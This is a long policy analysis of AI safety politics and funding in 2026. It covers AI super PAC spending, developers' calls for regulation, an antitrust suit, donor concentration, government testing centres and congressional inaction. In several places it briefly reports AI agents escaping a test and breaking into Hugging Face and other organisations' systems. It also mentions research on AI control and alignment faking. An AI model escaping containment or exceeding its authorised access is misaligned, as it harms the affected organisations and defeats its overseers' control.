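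These committees can influence legislators by replacing an opponent with a friendlier member or by frightening other members into leaving AI alone. Super PACs funded by cryptocurrency companies tried both in 2024. Campaign Legal Center, which supports tighter campaign finance rules, finds in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors followed the same model and gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms.

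AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, by the count that Stan uses. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses another tracker and divides its $72.3 million total by side. Committees that favoured light regulation spent $27.9 million, while those that favoured safety rules or wanted to restrain the industry for other reasons spent $44.4 million. In October, one campaigner had told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation, which was not true of these elections but may describe how things feel in Washington.

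Here are some of the races where the money went and what happened.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1M against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15M for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8M for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
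| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |

The figures for the last three races come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Sources disagree somewhat on the larger sums. White counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money for Graham, and Sledge puts the two networks' total spending on Bores at $21.3 million, about $2 million less than the sum of Stan's figures.

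The primary was an imperfect test of whether a legislator could survive regulating AI developers, because Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future helped to defeat the person it had targeted but did not clearly get a more favourable member. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the losing side. We cannot tell from the winner's margin how much either campaign moved voters, because nobody knows how they would have voted without the advertisements.

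The effect of AI money on the general election is even harder to judge. Republicans lost several Senate races that had no particular connection to AI, so Graham might have lost even without AI money. AI was also unpopular enough to become a line of attack. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

A high win rate would not have been good evidence of influence either. By late October only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge, and Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. White describes this as backing near-certain winners, which improves a committee's record and may buy goodwill from the new members.

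Fear is the more plausible route to influence, because hundreds of legislators can take one expensive attack as a warning. Leading the Future spent well over what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 to oppose Bores. Researchers could test for the effect by checking whether members in close races were more likely than those in safe seats to stop sponsoring AI bills after that primary, but no such study has appeared. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and the results since then give members less reason to fear it.

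### When developers ask for limits

Developers also influence the agenda by warning about their own products. A warning from the head of an AI company gets attention partly because it seems to go against the company's interests. In September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had broken into outside organisations, Amodei and Altman both called for slower progress.

Some legislators doubted the executives' warnings. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) quotes Representative Troy Downing, who pointed out that anyone crying "gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own company. Representative Brad Knott suspected big businesses of using government to suppress competition. Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI task force, wanted Congress to act soon, citing recent "warning shots." His reaction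 suggests that these incidents may have been more persuasive than the executives' appeals, although the public knew about them largely because the companies had reported them.

The companies also disagreed about what Congress should do, so legislators could not simply follow the developers' advice. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the talks could end with the industry policing itself.

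The executives may mean their warnings. They see unreleased models before anyone else does, and some were worried about catastrophe long before they had a business to protect. Downing's challenge is weaker than it sounds, because one company stopping achieves little while its rivals carry on. An executive who sincerely wanted all developers to slow down would therefore ask for a rule that applied to all of them.

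The other reading is that the warnings help the companies. A frightening product also sounds powerful, which can please investors. A company that helps write the rules can make its existing practices the standard, so that only its rivals have to change. Complying can also take a much larger share of a small firm's revenue. A rule that cost every developer $5 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of revenue from a company with sales of $10 billion, but 10 per cent from one with sales of $50 million.

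The design of a proposal is therefore useful evidence of why a developer supports it. Most of SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic's support for it is hard to explain as an attempt to harm start-ups. It could still be an attempt to burden other large companies that had been less careful. Support for a licence that every developer needs, large or small, would look more suspicious.

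Comparing what a company says in public with what it asks for in private would also help. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation publicly are much less supportive privately. Letters, draft amendments and instructions to trade associations would show whether a company that calls for strict limits also works to remove the penalties for exceeding them. Another test is whether the company keeps supporting a rule after it has become expensive for the company and the public has lost interest.

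The record so far fits mixed motives better than either sincere concern or self-interest alone. A person can fear a technology and still prefer the safety law that burdens their own company least. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and endorsed SB 53, but it also asked California to weaken enforcement in SB 1047. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and wanted federal law to override state laws, yet its chief executive has asked for licensing and slower progress. Donations by Brockman, OpenAI's president, make the company's position harder to interpret because they did not come from the company itself.

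### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Customers who pay for better models lose out if every supplier agrees to improve them more slowly, much as they would if suppliers agreed to raise prices. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

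American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict their own trade, but it can punish them for agreeing privately to the same restriction. AI developers therefore have a legal reason to ask Congress for restrictions, which makes such a request slightly weaker evidence of a plot against rivals. Legislators may also have to act before developers can coordinate a slowdown without legal risk, so inaction in Congress could delay voluntary restraint as well as regulation.

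Similar public statements by executives are not enough to prove an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need evidence of private contact. If the case gets far enough for the court to order the companies to hand over internal documents, those could reveal more about why the companies called for limits than any of their public statements.

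## What steers philanthropic and government funders

A researcher who wants a large grant for AI safety has few funders to persuade. In 2025 one foundation, Coefficient Giving, supplied $409 million of the roughly $566 million on Manifund's list of funders, or 72 per cent. Part of its total came from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and its share is 67 per cent if that fund is left out of both figures.

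### One very large donor

Economists often measure a market's concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equally large suppliers that would make the market just as concentrated. For the donors on Manifund's list, this number is about 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. Concentration is falling because other donors are growing faster than Coefficient, whose expected share for 2026 is 54 per cent, or 42 per cent counting only money that funders had disclosed by November.

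The thirteen names on the list also represent fewer than thirteen separate fortunes. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest. Both men then backed the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which donors share the cost of grants.

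Acknowledgements in research papers show the same imbalance among specialist donors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, received credit in 120 safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences. The Long-Term Future Fund came next with 10, followed by the Future of Life Institute with 8.

But 120 papers are only about 5 per cent of the safety papers there, and most of the recent ones have no visible tie to any specialist organisation or donor. Coefficient therefore dominates AI safety philanthropy but not the published research. Its influence is probably greatest over work that universities and companies rarely pay for, such as new organisations, training courses, outside investigations of developers, and fellowships that place technical advisers in congressional offices.

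### How a donor shapes a field

The most direct method is a call for proposals. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call, offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. It describes the projects the donors want and the ones they will not fund. A political scientist who is still planning a project on chip exports now has a good reason to write about the Netherlands or South Korea.

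Open Philanthropy's technical grants from 2024 suggest how strong this effect can be. In late 2023 the foundation asked for proposals to build harder tests for AI agents. An October 2024 analysis of its grants database put its technical AI safety grants for the year to date at about $28 million, with 68 per cent going to evaluations and benchmarks.

Benchmarks also suit donors because they produce a dataset and a set of scores by a certain date, so staff can easily tell whether the researchers delivered. Theoretical work on how to specify an AI system's goals may take three years and fail in an instructive way, which someone deciding whether to renew the grant can't easily distinguish from an ordinary failure. Because the foundation had also asked for benchmarks, it is unclear from the 2024 figures whether its request or the ease of measuring results mattered more.

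The emphasis has since widened. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, $36.6 million for work on AI control and on models that fake agreement with their training. Few papers at the leading conferences are mainly about control. The grant seems to show an advantage of concentrated funding, since a donor could back an unfashionable subject without needing a committee of reviewers from other fields to agree. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the foundation says it wants to grow without losing its willingness to bet on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics.

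### Why large grants and familiar names do well

As a funder grows, its staff have to check where more money goes. If investigating a grant takes one person two weeks, whatever its size, and each person works 46 weeks a year, 40 people could make 920 grants a year. To give away $1 billion, their grants would have to average about $1.1 million. Grants of $50,000 would total only $46 million.

Coefficient had 43 grantmaking staff on its AI teams in late 2026, and its average AI grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging roughly $7,200. It can make so many because the application for its smallest grants takes about 15 minutes and the decision takes five days on average. A funder cannot learn much about an applicant from such a short process, but it loses little money if a small grant is a mistake.

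Staff who are short of time also tend to look for projects themselves. Only six of the thirteen funders on Manifund's list take general applications, and those six expect to give $142 million in 2026, or 8 per cent of the total. A newcomer's chances are somewhat better than that figure suggests, because Coefficient has open calls on particular subjects. Still, Coefficient's staff find most grants through their own research. Macroscopic, which expects to give up to $100 million, does not answer most proposals. One Coefficient grant, $160 million to Resolution, is larger than the combined budgets of the six funders that take general applications.

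A donor who finds projects through existing contacts will naturally find people those contacts already trust. This is partly sensible, because a colleague's opinion of someone's earlier work may be the best evidence available. According to Lightcone Commons, there are few reliable signs of a good grant, applicants have every reason to oversell themselves, and much of the information about them is scattered. But able applicants whom the donor's contacts don't know, in Nairobi or Warsaw for example, will find it hard to supply such an opinion.

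Lightcone Commons complains that funders "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees" because they care about publicity. It runs a competing service, so it has an interest in making the usual way of giving look bad. But a well-known donor can be harmed by a grantee who embarrasses it, while turning down a good project does it no visible harm.

Donors also respond to one another. An early investor in a successful company gets more shares for each dollar, but a donor who funds a good charity first only saves the next donor some money, so each donor has a reason to wait. Lightcone Commons tries to solve this by splitting a project's cost among the donors who want it, in proportion to what each is giving in that round.

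Coefficient, the largest donor, also influences how other donors give. If Coefficient is likely to cover an organisation's whole budget, a smaller donor's gift to that organisation mostly saves Coefficient money. The smaller donor does better to fund work that Coefficient won't support, but needs to know what that work is.

### A disputed round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries not to give any one person's judgement too much weight. It appoints several part-time evaluators, called recommenders, who each state how valuable more money would be to an applicant at each level of funding. For example, a recommender might judge an applicant's first $200,000 very useful, the next $300,000 less so, and anything above $1 million worthless. The fund explains that software then goes round the recommenders in turn, each time allotting some money to the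 projects that recommender values most. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their numbers, and the donors make the final decision.

*SFF is very suboptimal* describes one recommender's experience of the 2026 round. The organisers estimated that the work would take 30 hours and suggested spending one of those hours scoring 150 to 200 applications, which allows 18 to 24 seconds each. The recommender read no application in full and often saw colleagues working from AI summaries. Applicants waited five months for a decision. Even so, the recommender thought SFF's choices probably achieved more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money.

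The organisers replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide the work. If all the other 29 hours went on those 50, each would get about 35 minutes. The organisers also pointed to a faster route, through which a group of trusted people had approved over $8 million in April and May. These fast grants also help decide which applications enter the main round, because winning one guarantees a place. More than 95 per cent of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had won a fast grant.

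A more serious dispute concerned who could reject grants. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, declined to forward some grants that recommenders had supported. It had asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals. In Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company admits that it first said these organisations had a veto when their role was only advisory. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake and acknowledged that the round had caused confusion, delay and a backlash.

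SFC invited organisations it had previously worked with or recommended for funding, and preferred those active in the same areas as the proposals. These reviewers know the subject, but they may also compete with the applicants for money and attention, and only four of the nine let SFC name them. Academic peer review has the same weakness, though academic reviewers do not usually judge whether applicants might inflame public debate.

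SFC says it does not want to support people who spread messages advocating violence, or work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" discussion of AI. Few people would object to the first test, but the second is much vaguer and could exclude a blunt campaign for a ban on superintelligence if SFC found its tone too alarming. SFC expects to refuse more grants if events around AI become more chaotic, which is also when campaigners are likely to find the largest audience. A recommender also described confusing rules meant to limit the share of money going to advocacy.

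SFF recommended $63 million, far more than the $14–28 million it had expected. A special track for projects on freedom, with an expected budget of $2–4 million, received $31 million, while the main track received $13 million. Applicants could not have predicted these amounts, because donors set the total and its division among recommenders only at the end. An organisation deciding in May whether to hire someone therefore had little information about how much funding it might receive.

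### Fortunes that depend on AI

Much larger sums may be coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The figure closely follows a calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion between them for philanthropy. Giving away 10 per cent of that a year would yield $37 billion.

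All causes would share that money. The last column below shows what AI safety would receive if it got 5 per cent, a share chosen purely for illustration. Ransohoff thinks annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. The final row shows the same calculation if the companies lost 80 per cent of their value.

| | Philanthropic assets | Paid out each year | Yearly giving | 5% for AI safety |
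|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransohoff's estimate | $370bn | 10% | $37bn | $1.85bn |
| Values double, faster giving | $740bn | 13.5% | $100bn | $5.0bn |
| Values fall by 80% | $74bn | 10% | $7.4bn | $0.37bn |

Even 5 per cent of the central estimate would match everything that donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would sell shares to the public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since done so. Chen, who founded Manifund, asked several knowledgeable people how likely an 80 per cent crash was within two years. One replied that the AI model Claude put the chance at 10 per cent, and that their own guess would have been higher, if anything.

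Existing donors could also lose money in an AI crash. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, and Chen suspects that their wealth depends heavily on AI. The Next Web worries that a crash would cut funding for scrutiny of AI companies just when that scrutiny mattered more. Whether it would matter more depends on the cause of the crash. If the technology had disappointed, the danger would probably have fallen too, and one of Chen's respondents made a similar point. If an accident or a price war had caused the crash, the dangerous models would still exist, and companies short of cash might take less care with them.

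Donors' interests could also affect what researchers study, even without any threats. If a laboratory gets most of its budget from people who own Anthropic shares, its director may choose a study of prompts over a study of whether Anthropic should stop training larger models, because the laboratory's funding will then be easier to renew. Outsiders would find such a choice hard to detect because it leaves no trace.

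The investigation of OpenAI's July incident is the best example of what independent money can buy. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, and Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at its offices. Redwood's large grant had come from Coefficient, whose money comes mostly from Facebook shares. Neither OpenAI nor a government agency had to pay for the expertise in advance. But OpenAI chose whom to invite, and money made from AI may fund the next group of investigators.

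Coefficient and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced in October 2026 that by default they would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. This removes their financial interest in those companies, although the malaria charity's income will depend partly on the price of AI shares. The policy does not apply to new donors whose wealth is in Anthropic stock.

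Astralis has a stricter policy. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It pools money from more than a dozen donors so that none dominates. It has roughly $100 million for 2026, so a funder can raise a substantial sum this way, but refusing employees' money excludes a large part of the expected growth in funding. Donors could instead sell their AI shares early and put the proceeds into a fund. That would protect both budgets and independence, but if the share price kept rising, donors would have less to give than if they had waited.

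In his defence, Berger argues that somebody has to pay for guardrails before governments are ready, and says of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He also rejects the description of Coefficient as "the Anthropic Foundation". His argument is strongest where public bodies have no capacity at all, as with a six-day investigation arranged at short notice, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the job with donors permanently.

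Tallinn's giving also seems hard to explain by self-interest alone. His stated priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, several of which could reduce the value of his own investments. But one donor's behaviour is weak evidence of how thousands of newly rich employees will give, most of whom have yet to choose their causes.

### Why ministries favour growth and security

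A government department has to defend its budget every year to a finance ministry and legislators, who want to know what the country will get for the money. Research that promises growth supports companies, jobs and universities in particular districts. Security research can draw on large existing budgets and on officials who are used to paying for protection against unlikely attacks. AI safety research has neither advantage, and voters give governments little credit for preventing disasters.

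*Super Intelligence*, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) page on its AI funding, justifies the spending by citing "U.S. global leadership and economic competitiveness". In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in science, to be drawn from NSF, NASA and other agencies. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

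AI safety research could lose funding without anyone deciding to cut it. Most of NSF's grants for trustworthy AI have come through general computing programmes, as the sample of its awards showed. If those programmes shrink to make room for AI in chemistry and astronomy, work on reliability and interpretability may shrink too. Some of the new money could help, since a laboratory that lets an AI system run experiments needs to know when the system is wrong, but scientists can meet that need without studying loss of control.

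The table sets this programme beside three public efforts closer to AI safety.

| Programme | Money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US programme for AI in science | $5 billion | Faster discovery and American leadership |
| US AI testing centre | Up to $10 million a year | Testing models and developing standards |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, now closed | $20 million in all | Safety guarantees for systems that learn |
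| Britain's Alignment Project | Over £27 million, partly private | Keeping advanced AI under human control |

The $5 billion for helping scientists is 500 times the testing centre's yearly budget, or 100 times if agencies spend it over five years. The gap shows that the government found it easier to pay for helping scientists than for testing models while research budgets were falling. Helping scientists is a much larger task, though, so the gap doesn't show that the centre should get as much.

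The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was an attempt to give safety its own place in NSF's budget. Researchers had to work on systems that would stay safe in situations unlike their training data, and had to support their safety claims with mathematics or tests. Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost. A donor can use such a partnership to get a subject onto a public agency's agenda for a fairly small sum, and the agency adds its own money, reviewers and university contacts. But NSF ran only a few competitions under the programme, so a young professor could not build a career around it.

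A proposed rule would also let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, decide which research proposals get federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the change was needed because too few proposals aimed at groundbreaking ideas. Peer reviewers can be slow to accept a new subject, so an appointee worried about AI could move money into safety research quickly. But few researchers would start a five-year project if a successor with other priorities could withdraw the money just as quickly.

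### The US testing centre

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISI, is small and lacks a secure legal basis. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Redwood Research's grant from Coefficient Giving was more than three times CAISI's annual budget.

The centre has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. Berger has observed that the American and British institutes both struggle to retain staff, which is unsurprising when the companies whose models they test can offer much higher pay.

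By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Publication lets buyers compare products and other researchers check the tests. Legislators who never see results have little basis for deciding whether the tests are good enough or need more money. Confidential tests can still help developers fix faults, and some findings about weapons or hacking should stay secret.

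Control over the centre has moved towards the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it, according to the report relayed by Reuters. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to those two men. Critics fear the administration could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

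Kratsios is also responsible for promoting the $5 billion science programme, so he would help oversee tests of a technology he is trying to spread. An agency in that position may well get both a larger budget and less freedom to publish bad news. While the reports remain unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the new arrangement has affected them.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, an administration could no longer abolish the centre by itself. Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate spending bill each year, because an authorisation only permits the spending.

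Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, which would have put the centre ahead of its British counterpart. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts it could hire. He withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill. The members agreed that the centre needed more money but approved the smaller figure because a less expensive bill meets less opposition.

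OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It has reasons to want this, since business customers may trust its models more after the centre tests them, and a capable federal centre strengthens the case for overriding state laws. Obernolte is working on a draft that would combine the centre's legal status with preemption of many of those laws. The centre's budget could therefore become part of a bargain over who regulates AI.

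### Britain's Alignment Project

The British government shares the cost of some AI safety research with charities and companies. Its AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. According to Manifund, the project's backers include the charitable funders Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business.

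The pooled fund solves several problems that funders face when they work separately. Researchers can make one application instead of six. Companies can contribute computing power that a university might not be able to buy. A public institute acts as an intermediary between each company and the researchers the company helps to pay. Outside contributions also make a small budget look like good value to a science minister.

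The arrangement still gives companies some influence. Officials who want another contribution next year have a reason to avoid subjects that would annoy contributors, such as how much a company should have to spend on safety. The project has not published a full breakdown of who gave what, so it is hard to judge how much it depends on any one contributor. It would help if the institute disclosed the amounts and kept contributors out of the choice of projects. The fund is also modest, worth roughly as much at recent exchange rates as Coefficient's one grant to Redwood.

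Joint funding can still support research that companies had neglected. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to keep underfunding research on the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other. In 2026, Google DeepMind joined the British research agency ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and two other charitable funders in offering up to $10 million for research on that subject. Applications closed in August, and the funders had not announced the recipients by November.

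## Alarming events and short openings for legislation

The British institute that runs the Alignment Project exists because of an earlier wave of alarm about AI, which began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That November, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments agreed that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

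Governments moved fast where they did not need a new law. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. But Congress passed no law on advanced models. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, ran nine private forums with executives, researchers and campaigners, and in May 2024 he and three colleagues published a list of ideas for committees to consider.

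The European Union passed a law largely because the AI Act was already under way and negotiators could add duties for general-purpose models to it. The US Congress had no similar bill in progress.

A president can quickly revoke an executive order. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. Three days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, he told officials to end all of the Biden administration's measures regulating advanced models.

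Trump then partly reversed his position. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public on safety grounds. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that models of this kind could find security flaws so quickly that by May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful ones. On 2 June Trump signed an order that lets developers submit a model for government review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that the order closely resembles the Biden requirement, except that it is voluntary.

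Two presidents had responded to alarm about AI, but Congress had not passed a law of its own. Congress faced a harder test in September 2026, because by then AI models had broken into other organisations' systems.

### From a resignation to a recess

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and he gave up his equity to leave. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by Friday dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action.

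Before Coxon's post, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed incidents of their own. The post revealed no new accident, so members of Congress seem to have reacted more to frightened insiders than to the break-ins. But Congress was in recess for much of the summer, which may explain some of the delay.

eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) describes the days that followed. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed within hours. On Sunday the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race with China. This put him at odds with Anna Paulina Luna, a fellow Republican, who had asked for a special session.

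When Congress returned on Monday 14 September, the House had four sitting days left before the midterm elections on 3 November. Senate Minority Leader Schumer demanded a classified briefing on AI for all senators. A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The same day, Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

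Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) covers the next day. Johnson said the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch.

Johnson could have found time for a safety bill in those four days if he had wanted one and members had agreed on which one. The House can pass a bill in an afternoon if two-thirds of its members agree, as it did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and that week's schedule had room for a bill on data centres.

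Some of the reluctance came from Democrats. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender, anonymously, "I think he's wrong" about Coxon, and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The concern is understandable, since nobody can check a prediction about the end of the decade until then, and a member who repeats it may look foolish in 2030. Yet this Democrat still wanted Congress to understand AI better. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, disagreed with Trump's "hoax" label but wanted the industry to write the first rules itself. Whether members believed the warning seems to have been a poor guide to what they wanted Congress to do.

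### What members proposed

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, found that dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow were already before the House and Senate. The main proposals aimed at the most advanced systems are below.

| Sponsors | What it would do | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R), House | Developers must build in a "kill switch", and Homeland Security could order a shutdown | Introduced |
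| Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), House | Large developers publish safety frameworks, and states lose the power to regulate AI development for three years | Introduced |
| Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D), Senate | The Energy Department tests advanced models for dangers, including loss of control | Introduced in 2025 |
| John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D), Senate | Companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them | Talks, no published text |
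| Mark Warner (D) and Brian Schatz (D), Senate | A board in the Commerce Department sets binding standards and sees new models 45 days before release | Blocked on 29 September |
| Bernie Sanders (I), Senate, and Greg Casar (D), House | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Announced that month |

The kill switch is the easiest of these to explain to a voter. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A switch is useful only after somebody notices a problem, and it does not help much with a model that anyone can download and run. It would still be a sensible minimum, and the government would learn something important if a company could not meet it.

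Obernolte and Trahan's bill resembles California's SB 53. Large developers would have to publish a framework that includes information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". In return, the bill would block state laws on AI development for three years. When the draft appeared in June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought it did too little. Some Democrats also disliked the preemption, although their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as evidence that the party was doing something. Trahan said the bill should "just be the start".

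Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require more of developers. They would have to take part in the Energy Department's testing programme before deploying an advanced system, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they refused. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience with dangerous technology and secrecy. Hawley presented the bill as a modest change that would put "a little more process" around tests the administration was already doing informally.

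Sanders and Casar went furthest. In the week of Coxon's warning, as Solender reported, Sanders promised a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Any such ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and it is hard to write one that excludes AI people already use but still applies before a dangerous system exists.

Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Lieu had also suggested privately to House Democratic leaders. Such a committee would consider AI issues in one place but would not regulate anything, and most select committees can investigate but cannot send bills to the floor. Members of existing committees did not want to lose jurisdiction. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported the idea because a special panel could learn about AI so that other members' staff would not have to.

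Under the bills, Homeland Security could order shutdowns, Energy would run tests, and Commerce would oversee the safety frameworks. Each department answers to a different set of congressional committees, so a member who wanted to combine the bills would have to persuade several committee chairs to give up some control before making the case that AI is dangerous.

### Why nothing passed

In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was fuller than ever. Models had broken into real systems, insiders were frightened, and the companies' own leaders were asking for restraint. But the president denied there was much of a problem, and so did the Speaker, who decided what the House voted on.

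The policy stream contained many proposals, but none was ready. Roll Call found that no bill had a critical mass of support. Even the House Democrats who wanted to delay the recess conceded that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, so they were asking Johnson to keep members in Washington without a particular bill for them to consider. Thune and Klobuchar had once come close to having a bill ready. A committee approved it in the previous Congress, but it expired, and in September 2026 they had not published its successor.

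The politics stream was the weakest. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, noticed that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI, but those lawmakers did not control the schedule. Senate Majority Leader Thune, a Republican, doubted that even his own bill would make progress. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing that was going to get a vote.

Several people could stop a bill single-handedly or nearly so:

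- Johnson could keep it off the House floor.
- Thune could keep it off the Senate floor.
- 41 senators could refuse to end the debate.
- Trump could veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

Dozens of alarmed members are a long way from any of those numbers, and they did not all want the same thing.

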